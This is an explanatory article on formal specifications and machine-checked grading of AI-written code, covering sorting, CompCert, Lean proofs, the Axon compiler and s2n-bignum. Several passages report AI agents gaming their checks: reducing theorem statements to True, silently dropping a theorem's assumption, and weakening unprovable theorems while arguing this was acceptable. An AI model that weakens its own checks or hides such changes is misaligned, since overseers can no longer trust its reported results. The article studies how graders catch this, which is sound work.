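# Software domains with reusable formal specifications, and what they allow in grading AI-written code

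## What a formal specification is and how it grades code

A formal specification is a statement of what a program must do, written in a logic or programming language with an exact meaning, so that a machine can check the program against it. Most software has none, and programmers work instead from prose documents, conversations and lists of examples, which leave room for interpretation. A few kinds of software do have formal specifications: compilers, assembly routines, cryptographic primitives, parsers, smart contracts, access-control policies and parts of standard libraries.

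Formal grading means accepting submitted code if a checker confirms that it meets a fixed formal specification, and rejecting it otherwise. The checker needs no information about who or what wrote the code, which matters more now that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls AI-written code plausible by construction, meaning that it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, but can still be wrong.

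### A specification of sorting

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. The definition in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of a textbook that teaches verification with the proof tool Rocq (formerly Coq), has two conditions. Let f be any function that takes a list of natural numbers and returns another. Then f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list L,

f(L) is a permutation of L, and f(L) is sorted.

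A permutation of a list has the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. A list is sorted if it is empty or has one element, or if its first element is no greater than its second and the list from the second element onward is sorted.

A sorting specification without the permutation condition is nearly useless, because it accepts a function that always returns the empty list, which is sorted. *Week 7*, a chapter of course notes on the proof tool Lean, gives this example. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a version for arrays, in which a loop overwrites an array of length n with the numbers 1 to n. If the specification instead omits the condition that the output be sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass.

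Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The repaired specification also requires every element that occurs in both arrays to appear in the result.

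The sorting specification covers only functional correctness, which means that a program returns the required result on every permitted input. It doesn't limit running time or memory, so a correct program passes however slow it is. It also doesn't require stability, which means keeping records with equal keys in their original order, so anyone who needs stability has to add that condition.

A specification for one part of a program may need to restrict that part's inputs. Insertion sort, for example, uses a helper that puts one number into its place in a list, and the helper works only if the list is already sorted. A function contract states what a function may assume at entry and must guarantee at exit. The helper's contract assumes a sorted list and guarantees a sorted list containing the old elements and the new one.

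Software Foundations writes its sorting function in Rocq's language, whose meaning Rocq's logic already fixes. Code in C or in machine instructions needs a separate semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in a language, or every instruction of a machine, does when it runs. A semantics is mechanized when someone has written it in a form that a proof tool can use. For larger systems, the specification is often a simpler description of the same system, and the proof establishes refinement, meaning that this description allows all of the program's observable behavior. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of software that serves language models. A model's next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, and his current project aims to show that a heavily optimized implementation refines that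 function.

### Tests and proofs as graders

A test suite runs the submitted program on a finite set of inputs and compares the outputs with expected answers. A sorting program could pass the suite and still fail on any list longer than those tested. It could even be a table of the tested inputs and their answers. People who train AI systems on tests have to guard against this. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications and programs, and gave zero reward to any program that special-cased the test inputs. A proof that a program meets its specification covers every permitted input, so a table of tested inputs cannot pass.

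However, code can be checked against the same formal statement by testing or by proof. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, an essay on what verification achieves, recommends running a sorting function on huge numbers of random lists, mechanically checking that each output is an ordered permutation of its input, and only then trying to prove that property.

A failed test shows an input on which the program goes wrong, but a program that passes every test may still contain errors. A completed proof rules out every violation of the specification. However, formal grading can reject correct code, because a proof attempt may fail only because nobody found the proof.

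Most formal verification uses one of two kinds of tool. One is the proof assistant, such as Rocq, Lean, HOL Light or F*. A person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and its proof, and the assistant checks the proof mechanically. In Rocq and Lean, a core program called the kernel does the checking. The proof can be as intricate as the problem requires, but somebody has to find it and write it out in detail. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof text, or 23 lines for each line of code. Thorough testing also takes a lot of work. The database SQLite has about 155,000 lines of C and 92 million lines of tests, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*.

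An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. A verifier gives the solver a formula that is true only when the code violates its contract. Suppose a function returns a when a ≥ b, and b otherwise, and its contract guarantees a result no smaller than either input. The formula is then true for integers a, b and r if the function returns r for inputs a and b, and either r < a or r < b. No such integers exist, so the function passes. If the programmer had swapped the branches, the function would return the smaller number, and the solver would find a violation such as a = 2 and b = 5.

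Loops are harder to verify because the programmer usually has to supply loop invariants, conditions that hold on every pass through the loop. Solvers also handle statements about "every element" with heuristics that can miss a valid proof. Donaldson reports that renaming identifiers or reordering assertions can make a previously successful verification fail, and that engineers at Amazon Web Services saw this brittleness grow with their codebase until it delayed deployments.

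### Three ways to reach a grade

In the simplest arrangement, the submitter provides code and an automatic solver decides whether it meets the specification. The code may include loop invariants and other hints, as in Dafny, a language built for verification. The grader does not need to trust the invariants, because the verifier rejects any that do not hold. This works as long as the solver can handle the checks required.

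Beyond that reach, the submitter can supply a proof with the code, and the grader only has to check that the proof is valid and proves the right theorem. Lean's developers have built a tool called comparator for this. The grader writes the theorem statement, known as the challenge, in a trusted environment. The tool builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. Lean's reference manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, including proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, a site for Lean packages, a pass guarantees that the submission proves the same statement as the challenge, that the kernel accepts it, and that it uses only axioms on a permitted list. Without the limit on axioms, a submitter could add the statement to be proved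 as an axiom.

The remaining option is to generate the code from the specification. Developers prove once that a generator produces only correct code, so its output is "correct by construction" and doesn't need to be checked separately. Lahiri places this approach at the far end of a spectrum that begins with tests. The user describes the task in a specialized language, completely enough for a verified compiler or synthesizer to produce the program. The description then replaces the submitted code, and the effort goes into writing the description or extending the generator.

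### The trusted base

However the grade is produced, it holds only if the specification, the checker, and the unverified code around the verified part are correct. Together these make up the trusted base, the parts where a mistake could produce a false pass.

The assumptions behind comparator, for example, are that its sandbox works as intended, that the user does not run it from a privileged account, and that Lean's kernel is correct. Users can weaken the last assumption by turning on a second kernel, so that only one of the two has to be correct.

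Larger projects have longer lists of components that must be trusted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of proof text in the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. The Isabelle-based checkers still depend on the Isabelle kernel and the system it runs on, a code generator, a compiler, the parsers that read the input, and the code that turns a result into a printed verdict. They also depend on an operating system and a processor, and few users have verified versions of these.

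### Why the specification is the scarce part

Until recently, the proof took the most effort. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for the first twelve years of his career before turning to randomized testing, thinks the leading AI models of late 2025 changed this. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof about random data generation and Turing machines despite having no prior experience with Lean. The model's mistakes wasted only time and computing resources, because Lean's kernel rejects wrong proofs. Kleppmann makes a similar argument and concludes that the challenge will shift to defining the specification correctly.

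*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into writing the specification, the code and the proof. A theorem prover can check the code and the proof mechanically, provided that the specification captures what the user wants. No comparable tool can check the specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another will expect 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Both readings can be specified precisely, but only the user knows which is right.

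One way to gain confidence in a specification is to prove it equivalent to a second one. An older edition of the sorting chapter, Pomona College's *Insertion sort*, defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbouring elements and once by comparing elements at any two positions. Students then prove that the two definitions are equivalent. According to the chapter, this exercise increases confidence in the specification but doesn't prove it right.

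AI systems can also write specifications, but so far less reliably than they write small programs. Wang and colleagues tested models on 300 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. An attempt counted as a success if it compiled in Lean, passed prepared tests and satisfied AI judges. On the first try, Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 93.0% of its programs and 57.7% of its specifications, and a 27-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task reached 65.7% on specifications. These success rates may be too high, because the team's reference solutions for the same 300 problems had passed similar tests and judges before one of the researchers read them and found errors in 21. Each specification came in two versions, one for proofs and one for running tests, and in nine cases both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, which a proof that the versions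 agree cannot detect.

So a new specification still needs a competent reader, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the effort of writing specifications as the fundamental constraint on the adoption of formal verification. That effort matters less when the same specification is used to grade many programs. If writing and reviewing it takes S units of work, and checking one submission takes c, then grading n programs takes S/n + c units per program.

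Those programs may be rival implementations of one function, as with sorting, or different programs that ought to share a property. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, mentions the Rust compiler's borrow checker, which guarantees that a safe Rust program will not generate memory errors. The guarantee covers every safe Rust program, but it is weak, since a program without memory errors may still compute the wrong answer.

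A mistake in a reused specification also affects every program it grades. A sorting specification without the permutation condition would pass any program that always returns an empty list, and a training process that tries thousands of candidates and rewards whatever passes could easily find such a program. Once the condition is added, every later submission has to meet it.

### Dodds's five marks and his hypothesis

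Why do compilers have usable specifications when word processors do not? By Dodds's rule of thumb, the most useful formal specifications often have five characteristics:

- Mathematically clean: fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it down.
- Easy to reason about: people can understand the system through it, by intuition or by formal analysis.
- Encapsulated: the system has a clear inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
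- Broadly agreed upon: designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- Stable under change: it changes little as the system evolves.

Sorting meets all five requirements. Two short conditions define it. They concern only the input and output lists, hardly anyone disputes them, and they stay the same when someone invents a new algorithm. Dodds calls systems that meet these requirements "naturally formalizable". His examples are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating-system kernels such as seL4). His examples of systems that do not meet them include the web browser and the PDF document format, which he discusses at greatest length.

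Dodds also hypothesizes that, given a good specification, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". No one has built a verified version of GCC, a very widely used compiler, but CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, shows how it could be done. Dodds bets that the job would cost less than a series of Marvel films, which he prices at $2.2–2.4 billion. If AI makes proofs cheap, he expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck because they lack specifications. Kleppmann is more hopeful, since he considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. But when Dodds has tried to write specifications with clients, they often could not tell him whether the system should allow a given behaviour because they had never thought about the situation. The two may disagree largely because they have different kinds of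 software in mind.

Both of Dodds's claims rest on experience, and neither is secure. He points out that his naturally formalizable systems are exactly the success stories of formal verification, so those successes are weak evidence for the five marks. He also concedes that what counts as natural depends on specification tools that took half a century to develop. As for the hypothesis, Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large developments which suggests that a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, and he notes that re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took the team about a person-year. Dodds would treat this as a matter of effort, but effort that grows so steeply can put a proof out of reach in practice. A domain with a clean, agreed specification where proofs stayed unattainable despite ample effort would count against the hypothesis. The five marks would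 look doubtful if formal grading worked well in a domain whose specification was disputed or kept changing.

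## C compilers: CompCert and the mathematical definition of C

A compiler translates a program from a language people write, such as C, into processor instructions. A mistake in the compiler can silently turn a correct program into a faulty one, so proofs about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, called compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". The specification is that any output the compiler produces should behave as the semantics of the source program prescribes.

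To make the requirement exact, someone has to write a semantics for the source language and another for the target. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler that he and his colleagues at the French research institute INRIA proved correct in Rocq. It translated a large subset of C into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first proof of a compiler had appeared in 1967, but it covered only arithmetic expressions.

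### Operational semantics

An operational semantics defines how a program runs, one step at a time. CompCert's middle stages use a language called RTL (register transfer language), whose instructions resemble a processor's but work on an unlimited supply of registers. Leaving function calls aside, a state in RTL consists of the current point l in the program, a table R of register values, and the memory M. The rule for addition is:

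If the instruction at l adds r1 and r2, stores the sum in r and continues at l′, then (l, R, M) steps to (l′, R[r ← R(r1) + R(r2)], M).

Here R[r ← v] is the table R with the entry for r changed to v. A conditional branch leaves R and M unchanged, and its condition determines the next point. An undefined operation, such as reading beyond the end of an array, makes the program "go wrong".

The observable behaviour of a run consists of the system calls the program makes and whether it terminates, runs forever or goes wrong. Running time isn't included, so an optimizer can change it.

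### The preservation theorem

Let S be a source program and T the assembly code that the compiler makes from it. The strictest demand would be that S and T have exactly the same behaviours, but this is too much to ask of a C compiler. C allows several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and a compiler may settle on one. It may also delete a division whose result is never used. If that was a division by zero, S goes wrong where T carries on. CompCert's theorem permits both:

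If Compile(S) = OK(T) and S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S.

This is refinement, with the source program as the higher-level description. Anything proved about every behaviour of S therefore also holds for T. If S never opens a valve before reading the pressure sensor, then T never does either, because every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S. So one proof about the compiler covers every program and every requirement of this kind.

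The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy treats failure to compile as a quality issue, to be settled by testing.

### Proving one pass at a time

CompCert works in passes, each of which makes one kind of change. The 2009 version had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages, each with its own semantics.

The proof of a pass works by simulation. It first defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the transformed one. It then shows that whenever the original takes a step from a matching state, the transformed program can make the same system calls and reach a matching state again. If the starting states match, the complete runs do too. Because the assembly language is deterministic, it is enough to prove the simulation in this direction, from the original program to the transformed one.

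Register allocation, for example, is the pass that assigns each of RTL's unlimited registers r a place φ(r), which is either one of the processor's few registers or a slot on the stack. Leroy's definition of matching requires r and φ(r) to have the same value only when r is live, meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring equal values for every r would fail whenever two RTL registers share a place, which they must often do. If the program has finished with r1 before it computes r2, both can use the same place. The old value of r1 is lost, but no later instruction reads it.

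Correct passes compose because refinement is transitive. Suppose one such pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into T. If S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S, so I cannot go wrong either. Every behaviour of T is then a behaviour of I, and therefore of S.

A grader can use one theorem to grade any new optimization, because the theorem doesn't depend on how the optimization works. A developer who adds a pass has to prove it correct and fit that proof into the chain, but the statement of the theorem about the whole compiler stays the same. The grader has to confirm that the proof checker accepts the theorem and that nobody has changed its statement, its axioms, or the semantics of the source and target languages.

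A developer can also leave a compiler pass unverified and check its output each time. In 2009, CompCert used an unverified heuristic to choose φ, which assigns each register a place, because the heuristic would have been hard to prove correct. A small verified checker tested whether registers in use at the same time had different places, and stopped the compilation if they did not. This guarantee is as strong as for a verified pass, though a bug in the heuristic can make compilation fail.

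### One line of C under two definitions

Whether an optimization is correct depends on the semantics. Suppose x is a signed 32-bit integer and a compiler replaces the test x + 1 > x with "true". This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so x + 1 overflows when x has that value.

GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that signed overflow is undefined behaviour under the C standard, after which the program may do anything. A program that reaches the overflow has gone wrong, so the theorem does not cover it. For every other x the test is true, so the replacement is legal. According to the SEI coding guidelines, GCC may assume that signed integers never overflow unless the programmer passes an option such as -fwrapv, which makes them wrap around.

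CompCert's own dialect of C defines the result as the exact sum reduced modulo 2^32 into the range of signed integers, so 2,147,483,647 + 1 becomes −2,147,483,648. The test is then false, and a program that prints its result prints 0 for this x. The "optimized" version prints 1, which is not a behaviour of the source, so the replacement cannot be proved correct for this value.

CompCert's definition is compatible with the standard, which permits any outcome here, including wrapping. Grading against it is stricter for optimizers and more lenient for programmers. C code that relies on wrapping can be proved correct under CompCert's semantics and then misbehave when compiled with GCC's default settings. By Dodds's criteria, the compiler's specification is clean and stable, but people disagree about the details of C.

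### Cost, speed and remaining trust

The 2009 development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of all the languages 10%, and the correctness proof the remaining 76%. The semantics of the source language took 1,100 lines. To understand the final theorem, a reader has to study the semantics of the source and target languages, but can skip those of the intermediate languages, since an error there cannot make the theorem false.

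CompCert also produces slower code than GCC. In Leroy's small set of benchmarks, its code ran 12% slower than code from GCC at GCC's second optimization level. The gap was wider in *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where code from GCC 15.2 took about 20% less time than code from CompCert 3.17 on 29 test programs.

The original compiler's trusted base included the two semantics, Rocq, the tools that turned the Rocq definitions into a running program, and the unverified parser, assembler and linker. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert with random C programs generated by Csmith, and found bugs in unverified parts of the compiler but none in its verified optimization passes.

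Leroy considers the semantics the most delicate part of the trusted base, because no proof can show that they match the C standard and what programmers expect. He suggests expert review, running the semantics on test programs, and proving connections to other definitions.

### Moving the proof to Lean

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to port the verified core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean. One researcher directed the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. The port took about six weeks and turned 149,038 lines of Rocq into 391,963 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel accepted proofs of all 4,908 obligations the team counted, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Of the researcher's 1,071 messages, 951 were about organizing the work and only three proposed a technical solution.

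The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq source. In their first audit, they found 1,091 statements that the translators had reduced to True, a proposition with a trivial proof. Lean would have accepted the proofs, but the theorems would have guaranteed nothing. They also found that the project's build had compiled only its top-level file, so earlier successful builds had checked almost nothing.

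A statement that claims too much is easier to detect because it cannot be proved. One theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions in translation. The agents working on it found a counterexample and proved that the translated statement was false. Another group of proof obligations was false because a faulty conversion turned 1.0 into the integer 0.

Finding weak statements requires comparing them with the source. This review and the repairs that followed used about 59% of the recorded tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with about 27% for automatic proof reconstruction. The team suspects it could have stopped reviewing earlier, because the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven rounds.

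Nobody has proved that the Lean semantics of C equals the Rocq original. As evidence, the team compiled 18,807 programs in both versions with optimization on and found the RTL code identical after each of nine stages. They also compared 202 functions of the specification on 37.4 million inputs and found no difference. These tests are strong evidence that the agents translated the early passes faithfully, but much weaker evidence about the theorem. If a rule in the new semantics wrongly made some C programs undefined, the guarantee would no longer cover those programs, and every test result would stay the same.

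### Letting agents optimize under a fixed theorem

The same team then asked GPT-6 Astra to make the compiled programs run faster, once in the Lean version and once in the Rocq version, with 24 hours of active work for each. The agent could make any change to the compiler as long as the preservation theorem still held, the tests passed and compilation did not become too slow.

| Selected compiler | Runtime, 29 small programs | Runtime, 10 SPEC inputs | New verified passes |
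|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq version | 2.3% lower | 2.2% lower | 0 |
| Lean version | 11.7% lower | 6.9% lower | 3 |

The reductions are relative to the original CompCert 3.17, and SPEC is a standard collection of benchmark programs. In Lean, the agent added loop unrolling, path splitting and instruction scheduling. The scheduler swaps neighbouring instructions when neither depends on the other. Its proof has to cover the point where the original program has executed one instruction of the pair and the new program the other, so their states temporarily differ. It also has to cover jumps to the second instruction of the pair. The agent designed and proved this pass without human help, under a theorem whose statement does not mention scheduling.

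The difference between Lean and Rocq is less certain. Each model had only one campaign in each environment, so chance, the layout of the code and the model's familiarity with each language could all have contributed. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 also did better in Lean on the small programs, but Kimi's Rocq version was slightly faster on SPEC. Astra's Lean campaign began from a compiler whose output already took about 2% less time than CompCert's over all the workloads. Some of the inputs differed between the two environments.

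The agent tuned its choices for speed, which the theorem does not cover, on the same benchmark programs that were later used to measure its success. Wang and colleagues found no code that recognized particular benchmarks, but they do not claim that the gains extend to other programs. The winning Lean version also takes about twice as long as the original CompCert to compile a program. An agent in this setup can overfit its optimizations to the benchmarks, but it cannot gain speed by compiling programs incorrectly if it keeps the theorem and the semantics intact.

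Tests offer no such protection, and Anthropic relied on them to grade the C compiler that its AI agents wrote in February 2026.

### New proofs and a new compiler

AI has also been used for a smaller but less familiar task on CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own programming language. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the correctness of a compiler pass that names every intermediate result. She had once attempted this proof by hand and put it aside. Human experts had spent several months proving a related pass, and the model could use their proof as a template. The model's proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. She wrote almost none of it, only correcting two commands near the end of one file.

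The resulting theorem covers only programs that terminate. If the source program runs forever, the theorem doesn't constrain the compiled code, which could even stop with a wrong answer. The template handled endless runs by requiring the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. The new pass can violate this requirement. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two after translation.

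The model found this counterexample, but it had also removed the step bound from the statement in response to the obstacle, without reporting the change. Paraskevopoulou noticed when the weakened result turned out to be useless for the top-level theorem. In a later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), she reports that AI models have since extended the proof to programs that run forever, though with some frustration.

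*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote from scratch in 34 days. Axon translates a simple language inspired by Fortran into ARM assembly. Claude Code also wrote the proofs and the two semantics, which are about 200 and 500 lines long. About 31,000 of the project's 38,000 lines are theorems and their proofs.

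Axon also has a totality theorem, which guarantees that the compiler produces assembly code for every well-formed program and so rules out a compiler that rejects everything. The theorem is possible because only the basic translation needs to succeed. Each optimization comes with a certificate, a set of claims about how the old and new code correspond, and a verified checker discards any optimization whose certificate fails. Early on, one optimization pass wrongly treated a variable assigned a constant inside a loop as keeping that value throughout. The checker rejected the result for loops that assign several constants to the same variable and accepted it for the others, where the assumption was true. Rinard could therefore use the flawed optimizer safely, and he never examined its code.

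When proofs became hard, his agent also tried to weaken the theorems by reducing their conclusions, adding assumptions or leaving parts unproved. It argued that the unproved parts were acceptable. A tool like comparator, which fixes the theorem statement and the permitted axioms in advance, would reject all of these submissions.

Fixing the statement doesn't protect against errors in the semantics, and Axon has two such errors. Its compiler used a register called x18, which macOS reserves. The semantics covered the processor but not the operating system, so a proof could easily have missed the error. An ordinary test exposed it. Axon's semantics also rounds twice for a multiply-and-add instruction, once after each operation, while the processor rounds only once. In programs that use this instruction, the last digits of a result can differ from what the proof guarantees. Rinard only scanned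 the two semantics for plausibility, although they are short enough to review carefully.

### Grading single rewrites

A verifier can also check a single change to one program, without a theorem about the whole compiler. LLM-VeriOpt uses the results of such checks to train a language model that optimizes code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai et al., 2026) lists LLM-VeriOpt among several systems that rely on Alive2, an automatic checker for the intermediate language of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Alive2 compares the code before and after a rewrite, so training needs no specification beyond LLVM's semantics and the original code. But Alive2 unrolls loops only a bounded number of times, and it accepted just 38.2% of the test programs of another system, LLM-Vectorizer.

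Ye and colleagues avoid the bound on loops by asking the agent for a proof. Given a function f in Lean, the agent must write a faster function f′ and prove that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. Agents did this for 156 of 189 functions, sometimes with a completely different algorithm, although the median speedup was only about 12%. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but f′ must reproduce any mistake in f. CompCert's theorem has the same limit, since a verified compiler translates a faulty C program into equally faulty assembly code.

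### Languages with a usable semantics

Few languages have an up-to-date mechanized semantics. WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that web browsers run, has one, and CertiCoq can compile to it. CakeML, a functional language related to ML, has a semantics and a verified compiler. The virtual machine that runs Ethereum contracts also has a mechanized semantics, and several processor families have machine-readable specifications of their instructions.

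C++, Python and Rust do not have a complete mathematical definition, although researchers have formalized parts of each. A grader for these languages has to choose a subset and define it first. Even CompCert's C, which follows the 1999 standard closely, omits a few of its features. It also relies on the target system for most of the standard library, and the proof does not cover that code.

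## Assembly code: instruction-set specifications and s2n-bignum

Assembly language is the readable form of the instructions that a processor executes. Compilers generate it, but programmers still write it by hand where speed matters most, as in cryptography. A proof about the finished instructions doesn't depend on any compiler. Harrison (2024) notes in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* that machine code also has a simpler semantics than mainstream high-level languages. The library does arithmetic on very large whole numbers, and Amazon Web Services uses it for cryptography.

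### What an instruction-set specification defines

An instruction-set specification defines the state a program can observe and how each instruction changes it. On a 64-bit Arm processor, the state includes the program counter (the address of the next instruction), 64-bit general-purpose registers, the bytes in memory, and one-bit flags that record facts about a recent result.

Harrison gives the formal meaning of ADDS, an Arm instruction that adds two registers. If they hold m and n, the destination register receives

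d = (m + n) mod 2^64.

The carry flag becomes 1 if m + n ≠ d, meaning the true sum did not fit into 64 bits, and 0 otherwise. Three more flags record whether d is zero, whether it is negative as a signed number, and whether the signed addition overflowed. The specification also includes a decoder, which determines which bit patterns stand for ADDS.

The company or standards body behind an instruction set publishes its specification, and chip makers test their processors against it. New processors have to run old programs, so the meaning of an instruction rarely changes. Such a specification therefore meets Dodds's criteria of being broadly agreed upon and stable. It does less well on simplicity, since the Arm and Intel manuals run to thousands of pages.

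The manuals also leave some results undefined. For example, the x86 multiplication instruction IMUL sets certain flags differently on different chips. A formal model can allow every possible value of these flags, and a proof then has to hold for all of them.

### Arm's specification and the Sail model of RISC-V

Arm publishes its instruction definitions in a machine-readable specification language and has tested them with the programs it uses to check processors. Researchers developed Sail, a language for describing instruction sets, to bring such definitions into proof assistants. A translator converts Arm's definitions into Sail. For RISC-V, an open instruction set, people wrote the model directly in Sail. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, adopted that model as the official formal specification.

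The Sail tools use a Sail model to generate definitions for proof assistants such as Rocq and Isabelle. They also generate an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. The emulators for Arm and RISC-V are complete enough to boot real operating systems. This is good evidence that the models describe commonly used instructions correctly, but a boot can succeed even if a model is wrong in a rare case.

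Other projects use their own models. *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* (2025) uses an independently developed RISC-V model written in a language called L3. Its tools translate a program into a simpler language for analysis, then convert the result back into a theorem about the RISC-V instructions.

s2n-bignum's developers wrote its Arm and x86 models by hand from the manuals, so a misreading could invalidate proofs without anyone noticing. An automatic test therefore runs random instructions on random register contents, both in the model and on a real processor, and compares the results. Each round takes 30 minutes on eight cores. A similar test would probably have exposed the double rounding in Axon's Arm semantics.

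### From machine state to theorem

Each theorem in s2n-bignum is a function contract about machine states, with a precondition P at entry and a postcondition Q at exit. It adds a frame condition F, which lists what the routine may change. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, define the combined claim:

ensures(P, Q, F) holds if, from every state s in P, execution eventually reaches a state s′ that is in Q and differs from s only as F allows.

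A state "eventually" reaches a goal if it already meets the goal, or if the processor can take a step and every possible next state eventually reaches the goal. A routine that runs forever therefore fails, and so does one that works only when an unspecified flag is 0.

One example is the addition of two numbers that are too large for one register and occupy two 64-bit words each, so x = 2^64·x1 + x0 and y = 2^64·y1 + y0. ADDS adds the low words, and ADCS then adds the high words and the carry flag. The precondition requires these instructions to be in memory at the program counter and the four words to be in the right registers.

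The proof tool then does symbolic execution, which means it runs the instructions on symbols that stand for any values and records an equation for each step. The two result words are z0 and z1, and c0 and c1 are the carry flag after each instruction. The last column shows the case x1 = 5, x0 = 2^64 − 1, y1 = 7 and y0 = 3.

| Instruction | Equation for all inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADDS, low words | 2^64·c0 + z0 = x0 + y0 | z0 = 2, c0 = 1 |
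| ADCS, high words | 2^64·c1 + z1 = x1 + y1 + c0 | z1 = 13, c1 = 0 |

The postcondition is a single equation about the whole numbers, with z = 2^64·z1 + z0:

2^128·c1 + z = x + y.

Multiplying the ADCS equation by 2^64 and adding the ADDS equation proves it, because the term 2^64·c0 then appears on both sides and cancels. In the example, z is 13·2^64 + 2, which is the correct sum.

A faulty routine that computed the final carry from x1 + y1 alone would go wrong only when x1 + y1 is exactly 2^64 − 1 and c0 is 1, or about once in 2^65 random inputs. This error would make the proof fail, but random testing would almost certainly miss it.

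Harrison demonstrates the same method on a routine that multiplies two six-word numbers. Symbolic execution of 132 instructions leaves an algebraic identity to prove. The proof also has to show that some carries are always zero. For example, if a, b and c are 64-bit words, a·b + c is at most (2^64 − 1)^2 + (2^64 − 1), which is less than 2^128, so it fits in two words.

The specifications stay short even for more complicated routines. One routine in s2n-bignum multiplies two four-word numbers m and n for a widely used elliptic curve, and its postcondition requires the output to equal

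(m · n) mod (2^255 − 19).

The routine must also return to its caller, and it may change only the program counter, registers X1 to X17, the flags and the 32-byte output. If it overwrote X18, the register involved in one of Axon's errors, without restoring it, the proof would fail.

### Reusing the equation and the machine model

The library often contains several routines for the same operation. For example, it has two versions of 256-bit multiplication for Arm, because either can be almost twice as fast as the other, depending on the processor. Both must satisfy the same equation, but each needs its own proof because the theorem refers to the routine's exact bytes.

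Programmers can also prove a new version of code correct by proving it equivalent to a verified old one. Harrison and his colleagues did this after speeding up the arithmetic for RSA, a common encryption method, partly with a tool that tried many ways of using instructions that process several numbers at once. RSA became up to 94% faster on one of Amazon's processors.

The proofs take the most work. Mazzucato and colleagues count 615 routines with 1,013 proved properties and 860,000 lines of proof, or about 1,400 lines per routine. The specifications of the arithmetic routines are far simpler than their code. This is less true of newer additions such as the SHA-3 hash functions, whose specifications look more like programs and could more easily contain an error.

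Other projects reuse the processor models for different code. mlkem-native, an implementation of an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, uses them in proofs about its assembly routines and relies on s2n-bignum's tests to validate the models. Jolt, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, has similar proofs for its arithmetic, according to its *Trust boundary and review guide*. An undetected error in the models could undermine the proofs in both projects as well as those in s2n-bignum.

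### Asking a language model for the proofs

Human experts wrote the specifications and proofs in s2n-bignum. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a language model can write the proofs. It contains 2,284 theorems from the library with their proofs removed. The model receives a theorem statement written for the proof assistant HOL Light and must return a proof script that HOL Light accepts within a time limit. The limit ranges from two minutes to three hours, depending on how long the original proof takes to check.

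Of the theorems, 859 state that a whole routine is correct. The others are supporting facts, for example about bit patterns or machine states. The grader rejects any script that adds an axiom or uses a placeholder to skip a proof. It also requires each submission to be a single valid expression, so that a model cannot add other commands.

| GPT-5.3-Codex | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
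| All 2,284 theorems | 101 (4.4%) | 121 (5.3%) |
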